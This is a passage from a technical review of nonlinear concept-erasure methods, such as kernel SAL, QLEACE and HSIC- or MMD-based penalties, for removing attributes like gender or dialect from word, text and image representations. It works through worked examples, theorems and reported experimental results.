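The explanation may still be right for some other pairs. A degree-2 eraser is not trained to remove information in products of three coordinates, and a neural network can use functions that no degree-3 polynomial kernel can represent.

### Where the erasure failed

The Gaussian and Laplace kernels allow a more precise diagnosis because they are characteristic, meaning that two different distributions never have the same average feature vector. The linear kernel is not characteristic because its average feature vector is just the mean of the distribution. Polynomial kernels are not characteristic either, because they record only averages of products up to their degree. *Kernel Mean Embedding of Distributions* explains why the Gaussian kernel is characteristic. Averaging it over a distribution blurs the distribution, which the Fourier transform turns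 into multiplication by another Gaussian function. That function is never zero, so one can divide by it and recover the original distribution. *Universality, Characteristic Kernels and RKHS Embedding of Measures* (2010) calls the one-to-one correspondence between distributions and average feature vectors critical for methods that use these vectors to distinguish distributions.

If a Gaussian eraser had returned vectors Z whose average features were the same for both classes, Z would have had the same distribution in both classes, and no adversary could have beaten a constant guess. The neural network reached 97%, so the averages cannot have been equal. Ravfogel and colleagues do not make this argument, but it suggests that the Gaussian and Laplace erasers failed against other adversaries because they had not fully erased gender under their own kernels, rather than because the kernels were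 poorly chosen.

Yet the deletion seemed to work in the approximate feature space, where a new linear classifier performed at chance. The erasure could have gone wrong at three points after that.

The first is the decision to delete only one direction. This is enough to equalise the average projected features, PΦ(x), across genders, but the result about characteristic kernels applies to features of actual vectors, and a projected point generally has no pre-image. With the exact Gaussian kernel, the pre-images cannot all exist. The features of distinct points are linearly independent, so deleting one direction can make at most one pair of words identical, and a flexible enough classifier could still recover the gender of nearly every training word. If every projected point had an exact pre-image, the pre-images would have to be independent of gender on the training words, which contradicts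 this. The network that computes the pre-images can therefore only approximate the projected features, which still contain the concept.

The approximation is another possible cause, since the eraser used 1,024 features, while even a degree-2 polynomial kernel on 300 coordinates has 45,451. The remaining possible cause is the network's reconstruction error.

The experiment does not separate these causes, but training a neural network on the 1,024 projected features could help. Ravfogel and colleagues trained only a linear classifier on them. They say that testing another kernel would require computing pre-images first, but a neural network could take the projected features directly as input. If it predicted gender well, that would show that the deletion had left gender in the features before any pre-images were computed.

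Akbari and colleagues object that such methods stop only adversaries that are linear in the feature space, and this objection also applies to kernel SAL. They add that these methods would guarantee independence only if the feature map gave the representation an approximately Gaussian distribution, because jointly Gaussian variables with zero covariance are independent. Even this condition is too weak for a two-valued concept, since two classes can both be Gaussian with the same mean but different covariances. Akbari and colleagues' eraser, Obliviator, instead penalises dependence measured on the vectors it outputs.

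The objection is correct, but the vectors that Ravfogel and colleagues return don't reliably withstand even the adversaries that the method was designed to stop, which are linear in the kernel's feature space. An SVM with the same kernel is such an adversary, and SVMs scored high in the same-kernel test.

### What remains of the hypothesis

The experiment shows that this method does not remove gender from GloVe vectors with any of the 31 settings. The paper's results section says that the findings do not support the hypothesis, but its conclusion says that they contradict it. The first statement is more accurate, because the hypothesis requires only that one suitable kernel exists, and the experiment covered a narrow range of fairly weak ones. For example, no Gaussian eraser had γ above 0.2, although the Gaussian adversary had γ = 0.3.

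*Kernel Mean Embedding of Distributions* lists the Gaussian kernel as universal, which means that on a closed and bounded region, functions in its RKHS can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes. The RKHS therefore contains a close approximation of any continuous score a neural network uses to predict gender. But these functions do not all lie along one direction, so deleting one direction from the RKHS is not guaranteed to protect against every such network.

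Later evidence suggests that Gaussian kernels can work when the eraser equalises the classes' average features in the vectors it returns. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, also removed gender from GloVe vectors, using a similar but larger word set that included gender-neutral words. After linear erasure with LEACE, a neural network distinguished male-biased from female-biased words with 96.3% accuracy, close to the 97% in the transfer test. They then followed linear erasure with a projection trained to match the classes' average features under a sum of five Gaussian kernels. With 125 of the 300 dimensions kept, the network's accuracy fell to 51.8%, against 50% for guessing. They report similar results with a single Gaussian kernel.

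The earlier experiment did not find this kind of transfer from a Gaussian eraser to a neural network. However, the erasure also lowered the correlation between the vectors' similarities and human ratings from 0.70 to 0.64. Saillenfest and Lemberger trained their adversary networks for at most 20 passes over the data, so a more thorough attacker might recover more. Simai and colleagues list this method among the existing nonlinear erasers and say that such methods leave it uncertain whether the attribute is gone or merely harder to recover.

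## What does erasing quadratic information guarantee?

Saillenfest and Lemberger trained a projection to match the classes' average kernel features, which brings the averages close together without making them equal. A smaller set of averages, those of the coordinates, their squares and their pairwise products, can be made exactly equal. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (Quirke and Belrose, 2025) derives a formula that does this and returns vectors in the original space, so it needs no pre-images. Quirke and Belrose wanted to find out whether neural networks can still learn to classify images when simple statistics no longer distinguish the classes. Their experiments therefore measure how hard the concept is to learn, and don't include a second task on which performance should be preserved.

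### The theorem for polynomial predictors

A moment of order n is the average of a product of n coordinates, with repeats allowed. The first-order moments make up the mean vector, and together with the second-order moments they determine the covariance matrix. A polynomial predictor of degree N gives each class a score

η(x) = b + Σᵢ aᵢxᵢ + Σᵢⱼ aᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ + …

which may contain products of up to N coordinates. Quirke and Belrose prove that if every moment up to order N is the same in all classes, no predictor of this kind achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, for any convex loss. The proof is the one for linear predictors with moments in place of means: a score's average over a class is a weighted sum of moments, so it is the same for every class.

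The converse also holds if the derivative of the loss with respect to the score of a wrong class is bounded, is never zero, and does not depend on which other class is the right one. Cross-entropy meets these conditions because this derivative is the probability that the predictor assigns to the wrong class.

To see why the converse holds, suppose that the best predictor is a constant. Take a class j that makes up a share p of the data, and any product of up to N coordinates. Let M₁ be the product's average inside class j and M₀ its average outside. Let g₁ and g₀ be the derivatives of the loss with respect to class j's score, again inside and outside the class. At an optimum, the expected loss has zero derivative with respect to the intercept b and with respect to the product's coefficient:

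p·g₁ + (1 − p)·g₀ = 0

p·g₁·M₁ + (1 − p)·g₀·M₀ = 0

Multiplying the first equation by M₁ and subtracting it from the second leaves (1 − p)·g₀·(M₀ − M₁) = 0. Since g₀ is not zero, the two averages must be equal.

For N = 2, the theorem covers every polynomial kernel of degree 2, because γ and α only change the weights of the features. If the means and covariances agree, no SVM with a degree-2 polynomial kernel, whatever its settings, can achieve a lower hinge loss (the convex loss that SVMs use) than a constant predictor.

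### Three coin flips

A cubic predictor can recover a concept from a quadratically guarded representation, just as a quadratic predictor can from a linearly guarded one. Let a representation have three independent coordinates, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let the concept be C = x₁x₂x₃. Within each class, every coordinate has mean 0 and variance 1. The product x₁x₂ equals C·x₃, which also averages 0 in each class, and the same holds for the other pairs, so no two coordinates are correlated. Both classes therefore have mean zero and identity covariance. A quadratic eraser returns this representation unchanged, and the cubic predictor x₁x₂x₃ still gives C exactly.

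As with two coins, a rule of the degree we guard against can still be more accurate than a constant guess. Let s = x₁ + x₂ + x₃, and predict C = +1 when s(s − 2) > 0 and C = −1 otherwise. This quadratic rule is right on seven of the eight points, all except (−1, −1, −1).

The example extends to any order. Polynomial predictors up to degree N cannot detect the product of N + 1 random signs, but a predictor of degree N + 1 easily can. Equalising more moments is difficult because their number grows very quickly with order, and all of them have to be estimated from the same limited sample. A representation with 768 coordinates has 768 means, 295,296 distinct second-order moments, about 75.8 million of order three and 14.6 billion of order four. In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) stop at covariances in the preprocessing step of their eraser because they consider the leading second-order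 directions stable to estimate from about 7,000 examples, but not higher-order moments.

### How QLEACE moves each class

The theorem requires the classes to have the same mean and covariance but doesn't specify which. QLEACE, short for quadratic LEACE, uses the mean and covariance that require the smallest average squared change to the data.

Suppose first that the target mean m and covariance S are already fixed, and consider one class with mean mᵢ and covariance Σᵢ. Optimal transport is the theory of how to move one distribution onto another at the lowest cost, where the cost here is the mean squared distance that points travel. A known result says that moving between two distributions costs at least as much as moving between the two Gaussian distributions with the same means and covariances. For Gaussians the cheapest map is affine, meaning a linear map plus a shift:

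Tᵢ(x) = Aᵢ(x − mᵢ) + m, with Aᵢ = (√Σᵢ)⁻¹ √(√Σᵢ S √Σᵢ) (√Σᵢ)⁻¹

The roots are matrix square roots. This map also gives a non-Gaussian class mean m and covariance S, and it moves the points by the same mean squared distance as in the Gaussian case. That distance is the lower bound, so no other map that gives the class this mean and covariance can move the points by less.

It remains to choose m and S. Averaging the costs over the classes, weighted by their shares λᵢ, and minimising gives the Gaussian Wasserstein barycentre, a kind of average of Gaussians in which transport cost plays the role of squared distance. Its mean is the ordinary weighted average of the class means. Its covariance is the solution of

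S = Σᵢ λᵢ √(√S Σᵢ √S)

Quirke and Belrose solve this equation with a published fixed-point algorithm, which repeatedly updates an estimate of S. The formula then gives the maps Tᵢ.

In one dimension, with class standard deviations σᵢ and target standard deviation s, the equation becomes s² = Σᵢ λᵢ s σᵢ, so s is the weighted average of the class standard deviations. For two equally frequent classes with mean 0 and standard deviations 1 and 2, the target is 1.5. QLEACE multiplies values in the narrow class by 1.5 and values in the wide class by 0.75, and the average squared change is 0.25. Moving both classes to the overall standard deviation of the data, √2.5 or about 1.58, would give a slightly larger average squared change of about 0.257.

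If both classes are Gaussian, erasure gives them the same distribution, so the erased value is independent of C and no classifier can beat a constant guess. This is far stronger than the theorem's guarantee, and it covers Gaussian classes with equal means and different covariances, where linear erasure does nothing. Other distributions keep their shape, because an affine map only shifts and stretches them. A better choice of affine map could not, in general, match the classes' third-order moments either, because in 768 dimensions the map has about 590,000 adjustable numbers and there are 75.8 million such moments.

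The derivation also assumes that every class covariance is invertible. This assumption fails in the two-coin example, where the points of each class lie on a line, and for the sample covariance of any class that has no more examples than coordinates.

### Why the label is a problem

QLEACE applies a different map to each class, so a user has to know an example's class before applying it. Someone who wants to hide gender in a new biography must already know the person's gender. A user could apply the map for a predicted class instead, but then the classes' moments agree only to the extent that the predictions are correct.

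A second problem is that an eraser with access to the label C, as well as the data X, can add information about C to its output Z even while it equalises the means and covariances. LEACE cannot do this because it computes Z from X alone, so by the data processing inequality Z cannot contain more information about C than X did.

QLEACE can make classes easier for a nonlinear attacker to tell apart. Suppose two classes are equally frequent. Class A is 1 or −1 with equal probability. Class B is ±1 with total probability 5/8 and ±3 with total probability 3/8, with both signs equally likely. The standard deviations are 1 and 2, as before. On the original data, the best possible attacker guesses B for ±3 and A otherwise, and is right 69% of the time. QLEACE moves class A to ±1.5 and class B to ±0.75 and ±2.25. Both classes now have mean 0 and variance 2.25, so no quadratic predictor beats a constant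 on a convex loss. But the classes no longer share any values, so an attacker who checks whether x is ±1.5 is right every time.

Quirke and Belrose describe the same effect for images. Pixel values lie between fixed limits, so the images of all classes lie in one high-dimensional cube. QLEACE turns the cube into a differently slanted box for each class, and a sufficiently expressive network can learn to tell the boxes apart. As a result, a network trained on the erased data predicts the class better than one trained on the original data, which they call "backfiring".

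EleutherAI had already encountered this problem with linear erasure. Its *Oracle LEACE* describes a version of LEACE that uses the label to make a smaller edit. For two balanced classes, it shifts each class towards the other by half the difference between their means. In preliminary experiments, deep networks trained from scratch on the edited data often predicted the concept better than networks trained on the original data. EleutherAI therefore recommends the method mainly for editing the activations of a frozen model, which cannot adapt to the traces the edit leaves.

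Giving each class its own map is risky when the resulting distributions match only partly. If they matched exactly, the output would be independent of C, and using the label would do no harm. Quirke and Belrose start from this complete transport, and QLEACE is the version that matches only means and covariances.

EleutherAI's *Free Form LEACE* replaces the label in the linear version with f(x), the probability of each class given x, so the edit depends only on x. Users have to estimate f(x), for example with a neural network, which is difficult in high dimensions. The theorem also covers edits to any set of features computed from x, such as all products of two coordinates. However, the edited products would rarely be the products of any actual vector, which brings back the pre-image problem.

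### Two alternatives

ALF-QLEACE (ALF stands for "approximate label-free") applies the same projection to every example. It first uses LEACE to equalise the class means. It then finds the class whose covariance differs most from the average over classes, and deletes the direction in which that difference is largest. It can recompute the covariances and repeat this deletion as many times as the user chooses. Because the projection doesn't take the label as input, it cannot add information about the label. It also can't increase any other class's difference from the average covariance.

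ALF-QLEACE leaves behind every covariance difference outside the deleted directions, along with the higher moments. In the one-dimensional example, the only projection that equalises the variances deletes the coordinate altogether. The choice of directions is also not optimal, although Quirke and Belrose present each deletion as the best available. Suppose two uncorrelated coordinates have variances 2 and 1 in one class and 1 and 2 in the other. ALF-QLEACE deletes one coordinate, which leaves the other with variance 1 in one class and 2 in the other. Keeping only the sum x₁ + x₂ would also delete one direction, but the sum has variance 3 in both classes.

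The gradient-based method edits the dataset itself. An optimiser starts from the original images and adjusts their pixels to reduce a loss with three terms: the squared differences between the class means and the overall mean, the corresponding differences for the covariances, and the squared distance from the original images. Quirke and Belrose weight the terms so that almost no quadratic information remains and the images still look much the same. The method does not produce a function that can be applied to new images, so it cannot erase a concept from future inputs.

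They list the absence of backfiring as one of its advantages. Backfiring did not occur in their experiments, but the data processing inequality doesn't rule it out, because the optimiser moves each image in a direction that depends on the image's class. Perhaps the penalty on distance keeps the traces of the class too small for a network to exploit.

### What networks learned from erased images

The experiments use CIFAR-10 and CIFARNet, which contain photographs of objects and animals, and SVHN, which contains images of house numbers. The erased concept is the image's class, and the erasers act on the pixels. Quirke and Belrose trained plain feedforward networks (MLPs), the small convolutional network LeNet, and two modern architectures, ConvNeXt V2 and Swin Transformer V2, in various widths and depths.

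Their measure is the prequential minimum description length (MDL). To compute it, one trains the network on increasingly large parts of the dataset, plots the cross-entropy loss on validation data against the number of training examples, and takes the area under the curve. A high MDL means that the network needs many examples to learn the classes. The table gives the MDL on CIFAR-10 for networks of the base size, after Quirke and Belrose rescaled each pixel to mean 0 and variance 1.

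| Network | Unedited | LEACE | ALF-QLEACE | Gradient-based | QLEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 7.14 | 8.49 | 8.94 | 10.02 | 11.41 |
| LeNet | 5.62 | 6.59 | 6.83 | 8.71 | 8.68 |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 5.09 | 5.20 | 4.92 | 5.37 | 1.67 |
| Swin V2 | 8.18 | 9.00 | 8.67 | 9.29 | 9.08 |

LEACE made learning harder for every network in this and the other experiments. Making the networks wider than about 500 to 1,000 neurons did not help them recover. QLEACE made learning much harder for the MLP and LeNet, but ConvNeXt learned from the QLEACE images with about a third of the description length it needed for the unedited ones.

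The training curves on CIFAR-10 show how this happens. In the early epochs (passes through the training data), ConvNeXt and Swin networks had a higher loss with QLEACE than with any other eraser. After about 16 epochs, the loss dropped sharply and ended up below the loss on unedited data. Swin's loss stayed high for so long that its MDL doesn't reflect this reversal. Erasure also backfired on CIFARNet for all the MLPs with two or three layers, so the effect doesn't require a modern architecture.

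An evaluator who trained an attacker for ten epochs would therefore have ranked QLEACE as the most protective eraser, which is a serious problem for any erasure test that stops training early. A photograph of a ship already leaves little doubt about its class, so QLEACE can't have added much information in the strict sense. More likely, it added a second trace of the class that is hard to find but easier for a network to use, once found, than the contents of the picture.

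ALF-QLEACE, the label-free eraser, begins with LEACE and then removes further information, yet in most experiments it slowed learning less than LEACE alone. For ConvNeXt in the table, learning was slightly easier than on unedited images. The edit cannot have added information, so it must have made the remaining information easier to learn. Quirke and Belrose suspected that deleting the directions with the most variance partly normalises the data, which can speed up training. They tested this by rescaling the pixels, but the results were ambiguous. ALF-QLEACE now slowed learning slightly more than LEACE did for the MLP and LeNet, but not for ConvNeXt or Swin.

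Quirke and Belrose judge the known quadratic methods unreliable and advise caution in using them. They attribute this to backfiring in all of the methods, but that contradicts their results. The gradient-based method never backfired, and they argue that ALF-QLEACE cannot backfire. The advice is still sound for QLEACE, and the other two methods have other limits. But the experiments give little evidence of how much an attacker could recover from erased text representations. A higher MDL shows that the classes are harder to learn, but an attacker with enough time and data may still learn them.

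### Language and protein models

The map that QLEACE applies to each class was already in use for language models. Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) derived it in *Representation Surgery* for steering, which means changing a model's representations to change its output, for example from toxic to non-toxic text. Their method, MiMiC, gives one class the mean and covariance of the other, which it leaves unchanged. With standard deviations of 1 and 2, it would double the values in the narrow class. The average squared change would be 0.5, twice that of QLEACE. They report that their steering methods reduced gender bias in classifying professions, dialect bias in classifying sentiment, and toxicity in generated text. MiMiC depends on the label as QLEACE does, but this matters less in steering as long as the model is frozen.

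The only report on protein models is an informal one, in a reader's comment on d_model's *Discovering concept editing algorithms with LLM agents*, a blog post about using AI agents to invent new erasers. The reader describes an experiment on erasing secondary structure (whether a stretch of the protein forms a helix or a strand) from ESM-2, a language model for protein sequences. After an edit to the class means, a further edit modelled on QLEACE lowered the likelihood that ESM-2 assigned to the correct amino acids by 2%. The reader concludes that the model uses the shape of the classes as well as their means. That may be right, but the comment mentions no control edit of the same size, and a large enough change to the representations could lower the likelihood even if it were unrelated to secondary structure.

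The best evidence on text representations comes from Avitan and colleagues, who combined LEACE with a label-free projection that deletes the two directions in which the class covariances differ most. Averaged over 13 language models and three concepts, a newly trained neural network beat the majority-class rate by 18.6 points after LEACE alone and by 8.9 points after both steps. For gender in the biographies, the margin after both steps was 14.8 points. Some of the remaining leakage could be quadratic, since the projection removes only two directions, but deleting more did not reduce leakage further.

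## How do kernel dependence measures make independence a training objective?

QLEACE equalises the means and covariances of the classes but not their higher-order moments, and adding orders one at a time soon becomes impractical. A characteristic kernel such as the Gaussian covers every order at once, because two classes with the same average kernel features have the same distribution. There is no general formula for an eraser that makes these averages equal and keeps the rest of the representation intact. Instead, one can train a network to reduce a measure of how far the erased vectors are from this goal, usually the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) or the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC).

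### The distance between two classes

The mean embedding of a distribution is the average feature vector of points drawn from it. For a two-valued concept, let μ₁ be the mean embedding of the erased vectors in class 1, and μ₀ that of class 0. MMD is the distance between them:

MMD = ‖μ₁ − μ₀‖

Nobody has to write out the embeddings, because expanding the square leaves only kernel values:

MMD² = E κ(z₁, z₁′) + E κ(z₀, z₀′) − 2 E κ(z₁, z₀)

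Here z₁ and z₁′ are independent draws from class 1, and z₀ and z₀′ from class 0. The formula adds the average similarity within each class and subtracts twice the average similarity between classes. With a characteristic kernel, the result is zero exactly when the two classes have the same distribution (*More Powerful Selective Kernel Tests for Feature Selection*, 2019).

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is named for an equivalent definition, in which a function f from the RKHS with norm 1 gives every vector a score, and MMD is the largest difference between the two classes' average scores that any such f can produce. For a function of any other norm, the difference is at most ‖f‖ · MMD. Lowering MMD therefore lowers this bound for every function in the RKHS, although the bound is looser for functions with a large norm.

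### From class distance to dependence

HSIC also works for concepts with many values or continuous ones, such as age. It uses a second kernel, l, for the labels, with feature map Ψ. It takes the covariance between every feature of Z and every feature of C, squares them all and adds them up:

HSIC(Z, C) = ‖Cov(Φ(Z), Ψ(C))‖²

The standard estimate from n examples is

trace(KHLH)/n²

where K and L are the Gram matrices of the erased vectors and the labels, and H = I − 11ᵀ/n. Multiplying L by H on both sides removes its row and column averages. The trace then multiplies the two tables entry by entry and sums, so the estimate is large when examples with similar vectors also tend to have similar labels.

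*A Uniform Concentration Inequality for Kernel-Based Two-Sample Statistics* (2024) describes HSIC as the squared MMD between the joint distribution of two variables and the product of their marginal distributions. HSIC therefore compares the real pairs (Z, C) with pairs formed by shuffling the labels. If shuffling doesn't change the distribution, Z and C are independent.

The choice of kernels determines which kinds of dependence HSIC can detect. *FairSplit* (2026) shows that with linear kernels, HSIC reduces to a sum of squared covariances between the vectors and the labels, so it is zero exactly when the representation linearly guards C. With characteristic kernels for both the vectors and the labels, HSIC is zero only when the two are independent.

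For a concept with values 0 and 1, the simple label kernel l(c, c′) = cc′ is enough. The label then has a single feature, C itself. If p is the share of class 1, the average of Φ(Z)·C is pμ₁, and the average of Φ(Z) is pμ₁ + (1 − p)μ₀. So

Cov(Φ(Z), C) = pμ₁ − p(pμ₁ + (1 − p)μ₀) = p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀)

and therefore

HSIC = p²(1 − p)² · MMD²

One-hot labels double this value. In both cases HSIC is zero exactly when MMD is, so for a two-valued concept only the kernel on Z needs to be characteristic.

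The factor in front matters when the concept is rare. It is 0.0625 for balanced classes but about 0.0001 when class 1 makes up 1% of the data, so a penalty of fixed weight is over 600 times weaker for the same difference between classes. Rescaling the labels removes the factor. If class 1 has the label 1/p and class 0 has the label −1/(1 − p), the covariance is μ₁ − μ₀ and HSIC equals MMD². *Supervised Feature Selection via Dependence Estimation* (Song, Smola and colleagues, 2007) scales labels by class size in this way.

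### Four points by hand

In the coin-flip example, the four points (±1, ±1) are equally likely and C is the product of the coordinates. Take a Gaussian kernel with γ = (ln 2)/4, about 0.17. Each point then has similarity 1 to itself, 1/4 to the other point of its class, which lies at the opposite corner, and 1/2 to each point of the other class. The average similarity is (1 + 1/4)/2 = 5/8 within a class and 1/2 between classes, so

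MMD² = 5/8 + 5/8 − 2 · 1/2 = 1/4 and HSIC = 1/16 · 1/4 = 1/64

The trace formula gives the same result. After centring, the label table has 1/4 for pairs in the same class and −1/4 for pairs in different classes. K has four entries of 1 and four of 1/4 in same-class positions, and eight entries of 1/2 elsewhere. The trace is (4 + 1 − 4)/4 = 1/4, and dividing by n² = 16 gives 1/64.

With a linear kernel, MMD would be zero, because the class means are equal.

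### Judging the erased vector

HSIC training applies a kernel to the eraser's output, so it detects the dependence that kernel SAL leaves in its own features. We can treat kernel SAL's six output features for these points as the erased vector and apply the same Gaussian kernel to them. The squared distances double, so the similarities fall to 1/16 and 1/4, and HSIC is 9/256 instead of zero. An eraser that returns only x₁ keeps one of the two bits and brings HSIC to zero, since each class then contains +1 and −1 equally often.

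Akbari and colleagues describe the task as a nested problem. The inner problem is to find the largest covariance between a function of the erased vector and a function of the label, where both functions, which they call witness functions, have norm 1. The eraser is trained to minimise that covariance. Without the limit on the norm, sufficiently complicated functions would have nonzero covariance in any finite sample, even if the vector and the label were independent. Kernels allow the inner problem to be solved exactly, so there is no adversary to train. The eraser also outputs an ordinary vector from the start, which avoids the pre-image problem.

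### From feature selection to fair representations

Gretton, Bousquet and colleagues introduced HSIC in *Measuring Statistical Dependence with Hilbert-Schmidt Norms* (2005). They proved, as Song and colleagues recount, that HSIC is zero only when the two variables are independent, provided both kernels are universal and both domains are compact.

Song and colleagues used HSIC to find the coordinates that depend most on a label, which is the opposite of erasure. They preferred it to mutual information, which requires estimating the probability density and is hard to compute for high-dimensional data. In one test, similar to the coin-flip example, the class depended on an XOR pattern in two coordinates, and twenty more coordinates contained only noise. Using HSIC with a Gaussian kernel, they started from all 22 coordinates, discarded the least useful ones, and found the right two even in small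 samples. Methods that scored each coordinate alone, including correlation and mutual information, failed.

*The Variational Fair Autoencoder* (Louizos, Swersky and colleagues, 2015) turned the idea into a training penalty. A variational autoencoder encodes each input as a distribution over codes and learns to reconstruct the input from a sampled code. *Information Constraints on Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Lopez, Regier and colleagues, 2018) reports that the 2015 method used MMD to match the codes of different groups. In an experiment on face photographs, where the unwanted attribute was lighting direction, the 2015 method had to sort the directions into groups and compare each with a reference group.

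Lopez and colleagues instead subtract a multiple of HSIC from the autoencoder's usual objective, which lets them use the direction of the light as it is. They also prove that, when the label kernel is 1 for equal labels and 0 otherwise, HSIC is a weighted sum of the squared MMDs between pairs of groups, and they call the earlier penalty a special case of theirs. For two groups, the penalties agree up to a constant. With more groups, their values differ because HSIC with this label kernel also compares the groups with each other, not just with a reference group. Both penalties are still zero only when all the groups match.

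HSIC is still used for embeddings. *FairSplit* applies a Gaussian kernel to the embeddings and a linear kernel to one-hot sensitive attributes. But its theoretical analysis uses linear kernels for both, so HSIC there measures only covariances.

### Which parts have a closed form

For fixed vectors, HSIC has the trace formula, and the best witness functions are the leading singular functions of the covariance between the two sets of features. The best eraser has a formula only in restricted cases. Suppose the eraser outputs a single number z = wᵀΦ(X), a linear function of fixed kernel features, and a linear kernel judges z. Let A contain the covariances of the features with the concept, and B those with the task to preserve. The trade-off between utility and leakage is then

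‖Bw‖² − λ‖Aw‖² = wᵀ(BᵀB − λAᵀA)w

The leading eigenvector of the matrix in brackets maximizes this over unit vectors w. Computing it gives the global optimum without gradient descent. Each value of λ gives one point on the trade-off curve.

The linear kernel on z measures only covariance with the label features. Akbari and colleagues claim that this is enough only if the features are approximately Gaussian, citing *On Characterizing the Trade-off in Invariant Representation Learning* (Sadeghi, Dehdashtian and Boddeti, 2022). A Gaussian kernel on z would also detect other dependence, but the objective would then apply one kernel to the output of another. Akbari and colleagues note that this version has no closed-form solution, so they train a network by gradient descent, which may stop at a local optimum.

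### Matching distributions by transport

QLEACE uses optimal transport to match the classes' means and covariances, but optimal transport can also match their full distributions, which leaves no difference between the classes. Simai and colleagues place *Obtaining Fairness Using Optimal Transport Theory* (Gordaliza, Del Barrio and colleagues, 2019) among work that repairs data for fairness, for example by aligning the distributions of different groups.

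In one dimension, the best target averages the classes' quantiles. In the two classes that QLEACE made perfectly distinguishable, A is ±1, while B is ±1 with probability 5/8 and ±3 with probability 3/8. Full transport pairs the values of A and B by rank and moves each pair to its midpoint. B's ±3 becomes ±2, and its ±1 stays. In A, a randomly chosen 3/8 of the points move from ±1 to ±2. Both classes then have the same distribution, so no attacker can beat 50%. The average squared change is 0.375, compared with 0.25 for QLEACE.

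Like QLEACE, this repair needs the label of every example it changes. An eraser trained with an HSIC penalty needs labels only during training, but it has to change the data more. Without the label, a deterministic eraser in this example has to merge 1 with 3 and −1 with −3, which changes the data by at least 0.61 on average.

Simai and colleagues say that such transformations do not guarantee nonlinear guardedness. An exact transport of the full distributions would guarantee it, so the objection applies to maps that match only some statistics or are estimated from a sample. Estimation is hard in high dimensions. For distributions that fill a d-dimensional space, the transport distance between a sample of size n and its source shrinks only at about the rate n^(−1/d), so in 768 dimensions a larger sample barely reduces it. The error of an HSIC estimate shrinks at the rate 1/√n in any dimension,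 partly because HSIC is less sensitive to fine differences between distributions.

### Scale and bandwidth

A network can lower a Gaussian-kernel HSIC without removing any information. If it shrinks all its output vectors, they become more similar under the kernel, whatever their class. Simai and colleagues prove that HSIC tends to zero as the scale of the vectors tends to zero, while mutual information stays the same. In the four-point example, multiplying the coordinates by 0.1 lowers HSIC from 0.016 to 0.000003, but C can still be recovered exactly.

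One remedy is to adapt the kernel to the vectors. The Gaussian kernel is often written with a bandwidth σ, where γ = 1/(2σ²), and the median heuristic sets σ to the median distance between sample points. If the network shrinks its vectors, σ shrinks with them and HSIC stays the same. Simai and colleagues recompute σ for every batch, with a floor of 0.05 to keep the kernel from degenerating, and also rescale every vector to length 1 before applying the kernel. Akbari and colleagues found that this kind of rescaling worked better than giving each coordinate unit variance. However, the penalty then ignores the vectors' lengths, which could still carry the concept, so an eraser should also release the vectors at unit length.

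The bandwidth also determines which differences between the classes the penalty measures. When σ is much larger than the distances between vectors, MMD² is approximately 2γ times the squared distance between the class means, so the penalty does little more than linear erasure. When σ is much smaller, the kernel value between any two different vectors is close to zero. The estimate for the four points then approaches 1/16 however they are split into two pairs, so the network can't learn from it. Akbari and colleagues report that their eraser worked consistently across a broad range of bandwidths. Narrower kernels erased more aggressively, which they attribute to these kernels also detecting spurious dependence in the sample.

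### Bias and batch size

So far the four points have stood for a whole population. If they are only a sample, the trace formula overestimates dependence. There are three ways to divide the points into two equal classes, and under independence each is equally likely:

| Concept that the labels happen to match | Trace formula | Unbiased estimate |
|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂ | 1/64 | −1/12 |
| x₁ | 3/64 | 1/24 |
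| x₂ | 3/64 | 1/24 |
| Average | 7/192 | 0 |

Random labels give 7/192 on average, more than twice the value for the real concept, x₁x₂. Shuffling the labels of any two-valued concept gives an average of p(1 − p)(1 − κ̄)/n, where κ̄ is the average similarity between different examples. With balanced classes and the median heuristic, this is about 0.0004 for a batch of 256 and 0.000006 for a batch of 16,384.

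Averaging over many small batches cancels the noise but not the bias. The bias also depends on the eraser, since it falls as κ̄ rises. Training on small batches therefore rewards a network for making all its vectors alike, which needlessly destroys useful information. Lopez and colleagues consider the bias negligible when the batch is large enough. The unbiased estimate in the table, which can be negative, comes from Song and colleagues, who leave out each example's similarity to itself and adjust the other terms.

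An unbiased estimate can still be far from the true value. Song and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error is at most 8√(log(2/δ)/n) for kernels with values between 0 and 1. For 16,384 examples and δ = 0.05, this bound is 0.12. HSIC for a balanced two-valued concept cannot exceed 0.125, so the bound guarantees almost nothing at this sample size, although actual errors are usually much smaller. The bound also assumes that the vectors do not depend on the sample, but a trained eraser is fitted to its training data. *A Uniform Concentration Inequality for Kernel-Based Two-Sample Statistics* derives bounds on the HSIC error that hold for a whole set of functions at once, which is the kind of result needed for a trained eraser.

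### Random Fourier features

Large batches are expensive because the Gram matrix grows with the square of the batch size. At 16,384 examples it has 270 million entries and takes up about 1 GiB, before counting the memory for centring and gradients. Random Fourier features avoid the matrix. The Gaussian kernel is an average of cosines,

κ(x, y) = E[cos(wᵀ(x − y))]

over random vectors w whose entries are Gaussian with variance 2γ. Drawing D such vectors, each with a random phase b, gives D explicit features √(2/D) · cos(wᵀx + b) whose inner products approximate the kernel. HSIC is then the sum of squared covariances between these features and the labels, and its cost grows only linearly with the batch.

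Akbari and colleagues found that random features on the full dataset consistently worked better than exact kernels on small batches. Simai and colleagues compared the two methods at equal batch sizes, from 4,096 to 16,384, on three datasets. Switching methods changed the difference between utility and leakage by at most 1.9 points, and neither method was consistently better. At the largest batch size, exact kernels were eight times slower and needed about 9.3 GiB of memory.

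The approximation loses the theoretical guarantee because a finite set of features is not characteristic. An eraser could equalise all D averages and still leave differences at other frequencies. Drawing new features for every batch would fix this on average.

A permutation test on held-out data can check the result of training with any version. It compares the exact HSIC with the values obtained after shuffling the labels, so the bias affects both sides equally. Simai and colleagues ran the test with 500 shuffles on 20 separate subsamples of each size, before and after erasing dialect from BERT vectors of tweets. The table shows in how many subsamples the test rejected independence at the 5% level.

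| Dataset and vectors | 1,000 tweets | 2,000 tweets | 5,000 tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIAL-Mention, original | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| DIAL-Mention, erased | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| DIAL-Sentiment, original | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| DIAL-Sentiment, erased | 0 | 4 | 10 |

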